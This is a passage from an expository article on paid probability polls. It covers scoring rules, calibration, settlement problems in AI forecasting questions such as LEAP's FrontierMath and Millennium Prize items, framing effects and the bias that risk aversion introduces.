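# Eliciting Calibrated Probabilities with Small-Stake Paid Polls

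## What a paid probability poll is and what it measures

A small-stake paid poll is a survey in which respondents give probabilities for uncertain events and earn a modest sum, some or all of which depends on how accurate their answers are. Experimental economists have long used such payments to find out what people believe. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence now use versions of the method to collect forecasts from scientists, skilled forecasters and the public. They hope that a little money brings the answers closer to what people really think. The main dispute about the method is whether so little money can do that, or whether the answers mostly reflect what people like to say or what earns them the most.

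One such question is whether autonomous vehicles that need no human driver will provide at least 1% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a similar question that they asked a panel in 2025. They told the panellists that the share was about 0.27%, which they estimated by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 paid rides a day by the market's roughly 13.6 million.

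Suppose a woman who drives for a ride-hailing company answers 70%. The organisers pay her $8 for completing the survey and promise up to $10 more on this question, less $10 times the square of her error. In early 2028 the figures for 2027 come out. If the share reached 1%, she collects $9.10 on top of her $8; if it fell short, she collects $5.10. (The $8 is what Murphy and colleagues pay a member of the public per survey. The rest of the arrangement is invented for the example.)

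The $8 is a flat fee, which she keeps whatever she answered and whatever happened. The $9.10 or $5.10 is an accuracy payment, which rises with the measured accuracy of the answer. A stake is any part of the pay that depends on both the answer and the outcome. In this poll the accuracy payment is the whole stake, while in other designs the stake is a bet or a prize for the best forecaster. The stake can be paid out only after settlement, the official decision on how the question turned out, which is made under rules the organisers set in advance. For their own ride-hailing question, Murphy and colleagues named the companies' financial reports as the source for settlement, with at least three outside experts as the fallback.

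Her 70% is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly she expects the event given what she knows. Nobody else can observe it, so *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a review of ways to elicit beliefs, distinguishes the probability a person holds, p, from the probability she reports, r. The researcher wants r to equal p, or at least to be able to infer p from r.

A respondent may not have a p before she is asked for one. Charness and colleagues allow that people may be unaware of their own beliefs, and someone who has never thought about robot taxis may well come up with her 70% on the spot. They also relay a reviewer's question about whether the researcher wants the belief a person holds or the most accurate report of the truth she can manage. Paying for accuracy encourages the accurate report. If the driver spends twenty minutes reading about Waymo before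 she answers, her forecast probably improves, but the organisers no longer learn what she thought when she opened the survey. That is a problem if they are studying what the public believes about AI, though not if they want good forecasts.

### Scoring an answer

The usual measure of accuracy for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For the driver's answer the two possible scores are

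- (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens;
- (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, and a forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen gets a 1, the worst possible score. The driver's accuracy payment was $10 × (1 − her Brier score). Under this rule, a person who cares only about her expected payment does best by reporting the probability she believes.

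We can learn very little about a forecaster from a single score. If someone gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten should fail to happen, so a score of 0.49 on one question does not prove bad judgement. Over many questions, we can assess two separate strengths. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

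A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose Adam, Beth and Carla forecast the same ten milestones, and five of them happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 50% on all ten | five of the ten happened | 0.25 |
| Beth | 80% on five, 20% on five | four of her 80% events and one of her 20% events happened | 0.16 |
| Carla | 60% on five, 40% on five | all her 60% events and none of her 40% events happened | 0.16 |

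Adam is perfectly calibrated, but he only repeated the base rate, the share of such events that happen overall, so his forecasts are useless to anyone who needs to know which five milestones to prepare for. Beth is also calibrated, but her forecasts are informative. Carla sorted the events perfectly but was far too cautious, since everything she put at 60% came true. Beth and Carla still get the same average score and would earn the same money under the driver's payment rule. An organiser who looks only at the scores can't tell whether a respondent sorted the events well but understated her confidence, or sorted them less well but stated her confidence correctly.

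In practice, ten forecasts are too few to judge calibration. Someone whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still see five out of five come true about a third of the time. Good evidence requires a great many settled questions, and the largest collection so far comes from crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. This is encouraging for crowds but weaker evidence about individuals, because averaging forecasts can cancel the errors of badly calibrated people.

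Superforecasters are people whom organisers select for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could discriminate between events that would happen and events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

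### Opinion polls, tournaments and markets

An ordinary opinion poll collects attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and no later event can prove that answer right or wrong. The pollster worries about whether the sample resembles the country. Some opinion polls do ask about the future. Pew Research Center asked people what effect they thought AI would have over the next twenty years but, as Murphy and colleagues point out, did not define a measurable outcome. Those replies can't be scored, so nobody could have paid respondents for accuracy.

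A forecasting tournament, like a paid poll, uses questions that can be settled, and it usually scores forecasts the same way. But a paid poll pays each person according to their score, while a tournament gives prizes to the highest-ranked forecasters. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski and colleagues (2021) observe that payments based on each person's score are rare outside laboratories, and that most real forecasting is done in competitions with prizes for the top ranks. One example is the contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, which has a $10,000 pool for the best forecasters.

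Many payment schemes are hybrids. The Metaculus Cup, another tournament, split $5,000 among its human entrants in proportion to their points, which is close to an accuracy payment for everyone who scored. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers panellists $200 for a six-month stage and a further $300 to those in the top accuracy tier, combining a flat fee with a tournament prize. Below, a poll counts as paid for accuracy if any of the money depends on accuracy. How the payment depends on accuracy is discussed separately because it changes what an honest respondent should do.

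In a betting market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as the crowd's probability. No trader has to state a probability. Traders choose how much of their own money to put up, and they can lose it. The sums can also be much larger than in a small-stake poll. Hindustan Times mentions a software developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The price also depends partly on the market's trading rules. In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets in which a formula sets the prices were more accurate than markets in which traders' offers are matched directly with each other. In a poll, each respondent's number stays visible, a confident person has no more weight than a doubtful one unless the organisers decide otherwise,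 and under a rule like the driver's nobody loses money. Researchers such as Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) call systems that collect probabilities directly "prediction polls", and compare them with markets as a rival way to get a forecast from a crowd.

### The polls on AI

Three series of AI forecasts supply most of the examples in later sections.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will reach various milestones. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. Murphy and colleagues class earlier rounds among surveys that pay people for taking part, regardless of accuracy. This makes those rounds a natural comparison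 for polls with a stake, though an imperfect one because the respondents differ.

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They forecast threats to humanity's survival, including AI, as well as nearer-term events. The group that ran the tournament became the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the first results on the forecasts' accuracy in September 2025.

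The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the ride-hailing question above, in June 2025. Roughly every month, LEAP sends five or six forecasting questions to computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry (339 of these experts had answered by the third round), as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. It pays participants a flat fee plus prizes for accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) shows that the panel had reached its ninth round by September 2026.

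### What the money might change

When an organiser adds a payment and the answers improve, there are at least three possible reasons, and people who argue about paid polls often fail to distinguish between them.

Paying respondents might make them think harder. Charness and colleagues warn that unpaid respondents who find a question taxing may fall back on a default or a prominent number. But people also work at forecasts for their own reasons, so the effect of payment is easy to overrate. In LEAP's first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, though superforecasters received half the flat fee. Pew aims for ten to fifteen minutes with its American panel. The superforecasters may just enjoy forecasting, and comparing groups of volunteers can't show how much of the time they spent was due to the money.

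A respondent who thinks carefully may still report dishonestly, for example by arriving at 40% and writing down 70%. People may shade their answers to look good to themselves or others, or to justify something they have done. A stake gives them a financial reason to report the number they arrived at, whereas a flat fee does not, because it is the same whatever they write. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys methods that all turn the question into a choice between risky payments, in which telling the truth is supposed to be the better choice.

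Researchers disagree about how well this works. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasts under scoring rules of this kind were more accurate than forecasts without incentives. Charness and colleagues review the experiments and conclude that simply asking people does about as well as the more complex payment schemes. They suspect that respondents don't understand the schemes. Both could be right if people understand some schemes better than others.

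Payment also affects who takes part. A fee appeals mainly to people who need the money, and an accuracy payment may appeal most to those who already think they are good at forecasting. LEAP's experts were clearly not a random sample of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. However, reweighting can only correct for recorded traits, and the figures do not show how much the fee affected who responded.

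Any of these could explain why a paid panel beats an unpaid one. The cleanest way to narrow down the explanations is to enrol everyone on the same terms and only then offer a random half payment for accuracy. Any difference between the halves then cannot come from who signed up. It is harder to tell whether payment changed effort or honesty. If the paid half gives different answers without taking longer, honesty looks like the better explanation, but response time is a crude measure of thought.

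### Two ways for preference to get in

Murphy and colleagues note that participants in surveys on AI may use the survey "to express their preferences". This is called expressive responding, which means giving an answer that signals loyalty or attitude instead of the answer one believes. The driver may believe 70% but write 5% because she detests robot taxis and enjoys saying that they will flop. Under her payment rule, and given her 70% belief, writing 5% costs her about $4.20 on average, so she will still do it if saying they will flop is worth more than that to her.

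Her preferences can also affect her report by changing how much money matters to her. If robot taxis spread, her fares may fall, and a dollar will then matter more to her than it would with her job secure. Economists call this a state-dependent value of money. She can use the poll as a little insurance. By reporting 75% when she believes 70%, she gains about 28 cents if robot taxis spread and gives up about 73 cents if they don't. At the odds she believes in, that is nearly an even trade, and a driver who expects to be short of money if robot taxis spread may well sensibly take it, even with no wish to make a point.

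A larger stake makes the gesture more expensive, but the driver still has a reason to use her answer as insurance. Paying her only a flat fee removes that reason, but it also lets her say what she likes without losing money. Her dislike of robot taxis lowers her reported probability and her need for money raises it, so a report close to her true belief could come from two distortions that happen to cancel.

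## Writing a question that can be settled

The driver can collect her $9.10 only if somebody decides in early 2028 whether robot taxis reached 1% of trips. If she and the organisers disagree about what counts as a trip, or if the companies stop publishing their figures, even a perfect payment rule won't settle the question. So an organiser who pays for accuracy has to specify five things before anyone answers: the event, the date, the source that will show what happened, a judge to decide if that source fails, and a rule for what to do if the source changes.

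The full text of the LEAP questions, which Murphy and colleagues published, shows how hard it is to write a question that can be settled. For ride-hailing, they included any company with at least 1% of the American ride-hailing market or at least 5% of its driverless part. But they gave no rule for a ride that two companies report, which could happen when a passenger books one firm's car through another firm's app.

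A fallback can also be new data instead of a judge's opinion. LEAP asked how many American adults would use AI for companionship every day, and the Forecasting Research Institute promised to survey at least 1,000 adults itself if no pollster had asked recently. A survey is better than three experts' guesses, but its wording still matters. The 6% baseline came from a poll whose respondents decided for themselves what "companionship" meant, while the settlement rule also covers emotional support and social interaction, so the share could rise just because a pollster asked a broader question.

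Researchers also revise their figures. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, citing an early version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A respondent who expected use to double would have written 4%, roughly the revised starting point. A future edition of the same study is meant to settle the question, so he could lose money even if use did double.

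### When the source changes: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. It consists of hundreds of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that typically take an expert hours or days to solve. In LEAP's first round, the panel forecast "the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath" by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Murphy and colleagues gave a baseline of 19%, the best score as of 16 April 2025. The question covered the three existing tiers of difficulty and excluded a fourth that Epoch was adding.

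Epoch's reported score settles the question once the institute's staff confirm it. If there is no credible report from Epoch, the institute decides with the help of at least three experts in evaluating AI models, none of them from the panel. A report could be missing if, for example, the best systems pass 90% and evaluators stop running the test. If models turn out to have trained on the problems, the institute may adjust the score or discard it. If Epoch changes the problems, beyond adding the fourth tier, the institute will pay Epoch or another contractor to run the leading models on the benchmark as it stood in April 2025. If that is impossible, the institute again decides with the experts' help.

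The rule about altered problems turned out to matter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a new version released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In the three tiers that LEAP asked about, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295, so it changed or dropped 128 of the original 300.

Read literally, LEAP's rule requires using the original version for all three dates. The first date passed before the correction, and for 2028 and 2031 the correction triggers the promise to go back to the April 2025 version. Epoch still links to the original version, so a rerun looks feasible.

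The original version contains the errors. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. If all 128 flawed problems had wrong answer keys, a perfect mathematician could score no more than 57%, well below the median expert forecast of 75% for the last date. The real ceiling is probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the answer, but the choice of version would almost certainly change the score. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores for all models and left their ranking much the same.

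LEAP should keep to its published rule for these forecasts, though there is a decent argument for using the corrected version. Most respondents were presumably thinking about how good AI would be at mathematics, not about its score on a faulty answer key. But some may have suspected faults and lowered their forecasts, and they would lose money if the organisers switched. An organiser who chooses the version after seeing the scores can also choose who wins. For the next question of this kind, a better rule would accept corrections to the listed problems, leave removed problems out of the count and ignore new ones.

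The institute makes most of the remaining decisions, including whether a change is big enough to trigger the rule and which contractor and experts to use. A contractor would also need instructions that LEAP did not write down. Epoch lets a model run computer code and use up to a million tokens (short chunks of text) per problem, and a higher limit might raise the score. Epoch normally leaves out the ten problems from these tiers that it has made public, whereas a contractor could include them. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so the institute may also have to use its power to adjust scores for contamination, though LEAP gave no formula for doing so.

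A later LEAP question also uses FrontierMath, but under different rules. The panel forecast the average scores of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and of the best closed models across several benchmarks, of which FrontierMath is one. The question relies on the official leaderboards and has no rule for altered problems, so the corrected FrontierMath could settle it, while the original settles the earlier question. Its text also describes an average over "three benchmarks", but the 17.2% baseline for open-weight models averages four scores because FrontierMath's fourth tier counts separately. Weighting the three benchmarks equally would give a baseline of 22.6%.

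### Who decides that a problem is solved

In its second round, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million per solution. Mathematicians had solved one when LEAP asked. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

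The answer is yes if Clay credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. To judge whether the help was substantial, the institute would ask five mathematicians from the field. A majority would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If Clay makes no credible report, the answer is no.

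A real case tested this wording about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether, in these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents, about 10,000 working at once, found that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, and OpenAI claims to have proved two of the statement's four alternatives, C and D.

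Clay responded on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that Lean had confirmed the result, but that the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted any human had completely verified it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. By 20 November mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic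 researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

It is unclear whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem for the purposes of LEAP. OpenAI's agents wrote the whole proof, so the panel of five may have nothing to decide, but "apparently been settled" may not amount to a credible report that a solution exists. A strict judge would wait for Clay to finish its review. Clay considers a solution for the prize only after two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had printed OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would run until September 2028, after LEAP's first date. LEAP did not specify whether a report by Clay in 2029 about a proof from 2026 would count towards 2027. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but this shouldn't matter, because LEAP asked about a solution and not an award.

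A second claim fits the clause about assistance better. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Alpöge has already given the testimony that LEAP requires. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as saying that after he chose the approach, Claude "far outpaced me". Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and told the BBC that Clay's rules date from "a pre-AI era". Clay has not decided whether to award the prize.

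The panel's hardest task would be judging what mathematicians could have done without AI. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. His opinion would satisfy a panel asking whether humans would have found it in the next few years, but perhaps not one asking whether they could ever have found it.

OpenAI's work on a third problem, on the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics, shows how much this could matter. In November 2026, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI proof of the first half of the problem. The second half remains open, so AI has not solved the problem. If a human proved the second half in 2035, the panel would have to decide whether people could have proved the first half without AI. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, calls the proof a very important milestone.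 According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he also believes that ten mathematicians like Tadeusz Balaban, whose methods from the 1980s the proof builds on, would have finished the job by the 1990s. A panellist who agreed with him on both points would have to vote that AI had not given substantial assistance.

The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 will very probably settle as yes unless both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann proofs fail. The 2027 forecasts may depend on how quickly the Clay Mathematics Institute works and how strictly it interprets its own rule.

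### When respondents read different questions

A question can also fail because respondents interpret it differently. In LEAP's third round, the panel forecast the average percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues had vetted the question extensively, but they dropped it from the analysis because forecasters read it in opposing ways.

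Careful people could come up with different numbers. Suppose half of all pupils use an AI tutor for two hours of a 28-hour school week. AI then takes up 3.6% of lesson time averaged over all pupils, but 7.1% among those who use it. Someone reading quickly might answer 50%, the share of pupils who use it at all. The background material made that mistake more likely because it said that 75% of pupils worldwide had used AI and that 49% in another survey used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week, but gave no figure for lesson time.

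This can happen even when every forecast is honest and careful, and the average of the answers is then not a forecast for either question. An organiser can easily catch the problem by giving a few people an invented case like this one, with all the facts, and asking how the question should settle. If they disagree, the wording needs work. Written explanations also help. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words for each forecast, which is often enough to show what they thought they were forecasting.

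### Answer formats

Organisers can ask for a belief about the future in several formats, and some are much easier to pay for than others.

| Format | Example | When the organiser can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a fixed year | How likely is AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030? | When the event happens, or when 2030 ends without it |
| Year for a fixed probability | By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will have solved one? | When the event happens, which may be never |
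| Quantiles at a fixed date | Which FrontierMath score has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of proving too high? | On that date |

The probability that an event happens by a fixed year is the simplest to score, because the event either has or hasn't happened by then. But a single probability shows nothing about timing before or after that year, so LEAP asked about three years.

Asking for a year gives more information about timing, but the organiser may wait decades to find out how accurate the answers were. The organiser can avoid this by setting a deadline and treating any event that has not happened by then as happening on the last day. With a deadline of 2030, someone whose honest answer is 2028 can still earn the most on average by giving it, but someone who would have said 2047 can only answer "2030 or later", so the organiser can't distinguish her from a person who thinks the event will never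 happen.

Quantiles suit quantities such as a benchmark score. For the start of 2028, the median expert put the 25% quantile of the FrontierMath score at 38%, the 50% quantile at 55% and the 75% quantile at 70%. A typical expert thought there was a one in four chance that the score would be below 38% and a one in four chance that it would be above 70%. LEAP penalizes errors in each quantile. At the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for every point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for every point it is too low. At the 75% quantile these penalties are reversed, and at the 50% quantile both are 0.5.

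The lopsided penalty rewards honest answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance of a score below 38%. If he raises his answer from 38% by one point, his penalty rises by about 0.75 in the 25% of cases where the score is lower and falls by about 0.25 in the other 75%. The expected rise and fall are both 0.1875, so he gains nothing by moving. If the score is 60%, the median expert's three answers incur penalties of 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5, for a total of 10.5.

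Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% by the end of 2030. This is the share of experts whose middle forecast was that high, but readers can easily mistake it for a 23% probability. The median expert's 75% quantile for the same date was 93%, so a typical expert thought a score of at least 90% had somewhat more than a 25% chance.

### How wording shifts the answers

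The format can also change what people appear to believe. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30%. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs.

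The name of the milestone made an even bigger difference. Some researchers forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% point was 90 years away, compared with 40 for high-level machine intelligence. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation.

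These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers who forecast full automation had first considered several particular jobs. Thinking about how a machine would replace a surgeon may make automating every occupation look harder. If so, both the order and the wording of the questions contributed to the gap.

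### Could payment remove these effects?

Payment might help if the effects come from haste. A respondent with money at stake who is about to write 30% for the next 40 years might ask herself by what year she thinks the chance reaches 50%, and notice that her two answers conflict. But an organiser can get the same benefit without a stake by asking both questions and pointing out the conflict.

Money is much less likely to help if people have no settled probability until they are asked for one. A stake discourages misreporting, but the researchers who said 40 years and those who said 30% could all have been sincere, which would leave no misreporting to correct. A stake also can't help when two respondents honestly forecast different events, as happened with the school question. And nobody can credibly promise a small payment for a milestone expected in 2047, let alone 2116.

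A stake also leads people to take account of the settlement rule, which an unpaid respondent might not even read. Suppose a respondent is 90% sure that AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, but sees only a 40% chance that the Clay Mathematics Institute will count the solution by then. Under the driver's payment rule, with $10 at stake, answering 90% would cost her $2.50 more on average than answering 40%. If she answers 40%, an organiser who overlooks the settlement rule will conclude that she is sceptical about AI, when she only doubts that Clay will finish its review in time.

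An experiment could measure how much payment helps. The organiser would choose milestones likely to happen within a year and randomly divide respondents into four groups. Two groups would give a probability for a fixed date, and two would give a date for a fixed probability. One group in each pair would be paid for accuracy. If the gap between formats is as wide in the paid groups as in the unpaid ones, payment has not reduced the framing effect. If it is narrower, the organiser should add another unpaid group whose members answer in both formats and are shown any conflict between their answers, because this may narrow the gap as much as payment does for less money.

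## Choosing a payment rule that rewards an honest probability

The simplest way to reward accuracy is to pay in proportion to the probability a respondent gave to what actually happened. With $10 on offer, someone who answers 80% gets $8 if the event happens and $2 if it doesn't. This rule is easy to understand, but it rewards exaggeration.

Suppose the driver has read more about robot taxis and now believes there is an 80% chance that they will reach 1% of trips. If she reports 80%, she can expect 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $2 = $6.80. If she reports 100%, she has an 80% chance of $10 and otherwise gets nothing, so she can expect $8. Each point she adds to her answer earns her 10 cents if the event happens and costs her 10 cents if it doesn't, and she thinks the gain is four times as likely as the loss, so she should report 100%. Anyone else whose belief is above 50% should do the same, and anyone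 whose belief is below 50% should report 0%. The organiser would learn only whether each respondent's belief is above or below 50%.

People don't always notice when a rule rewards dishonesty. In an experiment reported by Bessler and a co-author (1989), people who forecast over many periods learned to exploit such a rule, but inexperienced forecasters sometimes missed the opportunity at first. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides updated in March 2026, gives preliminary results from a test of the proportional rule in which pairs of students discussed their answers by chat. Only one of more than 30 students brought up the advantage of exaggerating, and that student's partner dismissed the idea. The proportional rule might therefore work well enough in a single survey, but it would be a bad choice for a panel like LEAP, whose members answer every month and have time to learn.

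### The quadratic rule

Under a proper scoring rule, a respondent who maximises her expected score does best by reporting her true belief. The most widely used is the quadratic rule. Let S be the most the organiser will pay, p the probability the respondent believes and r the probability she reports. She receives

- S[1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens;
- S[1 − r²] if it does not.

This was the rule in the driver's first survey, with S = $10. Her expected payment is

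S[p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²)],

which simplifies to

S[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Only the last term depends on her report. It is a square, so it reduces her payment unless r = p. Misreporting costs her S(r − p)² on average. Her options include the following when $10 is at stake and she believes the probability is 80%.

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
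|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |

The quadratic rule works because each additional point of exaggeration costs more than the last. If a respondent who believes an event is 80% likely reports 81% instead of 80%, she gains about 4 cents if the event happens and loses about 16 cents if it doesn't. Since she thinks the event is four times as likely to happen as not, she expects the gain and loss to roughly cancel, but raising her report any further would lose her money on average.

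However, small lies cost the driver little. Misreporting her probability by ten points costs her 10 cents on average, and misreporting it by five points costs 2.5 cents. The rule also pays well for an uninformed answer, since 50% earns $7.50 whatever happens. If she had no idea before she started reading, her research raised her expected payment by only 90 cents.

Schlag and colleagues proved that if the lowest and highest payments stay fixed, any other proper rule gives weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around at least some beliefs. An organiser therefore cannot strengthen incentives around every belief for the same money by switching from the quadratic rule.

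The organiser could instead raise S to $40 and subtract $30 from every payment. The rule would still be proper, an answer of 50% would earn nothing, and a ten-point misreport would cost 40 cents. But if the driver honestly reported 80% and robot taxis fell short, she would owe the organiser $15.60, and few people would join a poll on those terms. If the organiser promised to cancel any debts, she would again do best by exaggerating, because she could expect $8.00 from answering 100% and $6.72 from answering 80%.

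### Why caution pulls answers toward 50%

So far the driver has cared only about her expected payment. Many people are risk averse, meaning they would take a sure $5 over an even chance of $10 or nothing. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse respondent can reduce her risk by moving her answer toward 50%, where she would get $7.50 either way.

Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each sum of money. With a square-root function, $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. Suppose the driver values her accuracy payment this way and ignores all her other money. She then chooses r to maximise

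0.8√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2√(1 − r²),

and her best report is about 74%. Compared with answering 80%, she gets 28 cents less if the event happens and 92 cents more if it doesn't. The adjustment costs her less than 4 cents on average. An organiser who takes her answer at face value will think she is less confident than she is.

This is one cause of the pull toward 50%, the tendency of people to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) proved that risk aversion has this effect under every proper rule that pays the same in both outcomes for an answer of 50%, as the quadratic rule does. The pull is stronger for more risk-averse respondents.

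The effect should be tiny in a small-stake poll. Suppose the driver has $1,000 in savings and thinks about her total wealth. An honest answer leaves her with either $1,009.60 or $1,003.60, and she has little reason to insure against a $6 difference. Applying the same square-root function to the total makes her best report 79.95%.

But people may not think about small payments this way. If the driver considers the payment on its own, her best report stays at 74% when the stake is cut from $10 to $1, because both possible payments shrink by the same proportion. Armantier and Treich show that for some utility functions a smaller stake distorts reports more. So experiments are needed to measure how much a small stake helps.

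Armantier and Treich ran an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, with 301 current and former university students. Each student estimated the chances of 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. One group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, then about $9, under a quadratic rule, and its estimates were biased toward 50%. A second group could earn ten times as much, and its bias was significantly stronger. A third group received a flat fee and only imagined the larger payments. Its estimates were less biased but noisier.

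This supports keeping the stake small, though the smaller stake didn't remove the pull and wasn't very small for the people involved. The top payment in the second group was slightly more than a local graduate's average monthly starting salary, so the first group could win up to about a tenth of a month's pay. An American respondent with $10 at stake has much less reason to be cautious. But Schlag and colleagues cite a well-known experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that found substantial risk aversion even with low sums.

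Risk aversion probably doesn't account for all of the pull. In the Burkina Faso experiment, the chances of some events were easy to see, such as drawing a number from 1 to 25 out of 100. Other events had the same chances but took more work to figure out, such as two dice adding up to between 2 and 6. The pull was stronger for the harder events, although the payments were the same. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI milestone that way, so this part of the pull may well be larger in a poll about AI, and cutting the stake would not remove it.

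Schlag and colleagues describe a way to correct for the pull afterwards. The organiser first asks each respondent about dice. If the driver reports 74% for events with an 80% chance, the organiser treats her 74% for robot taxis as 80%. The method needs many extra questions, so it is more practical for a permanent panel than for a single survey. It also fails for the many people who answer 50% for a whole range of chances, because a report of 50% could correspond to any chance in that range. Finally, it assumes that the pull is as strong for robot taxis as for dice, but the results for the harder events make this doubtful.

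### Paying with chances instead of sums

Another solution is to offer a fixed prize and let accuracy determine the chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, developed a general version of this idea. For the driver it would work as follows:

1. She reports 80%.
2. After settlement, the organiser calculates her squared error, which is 0.04 if robot taxis reached 1% of trips and 0.64 if they didn't.
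3. A computer picks a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.
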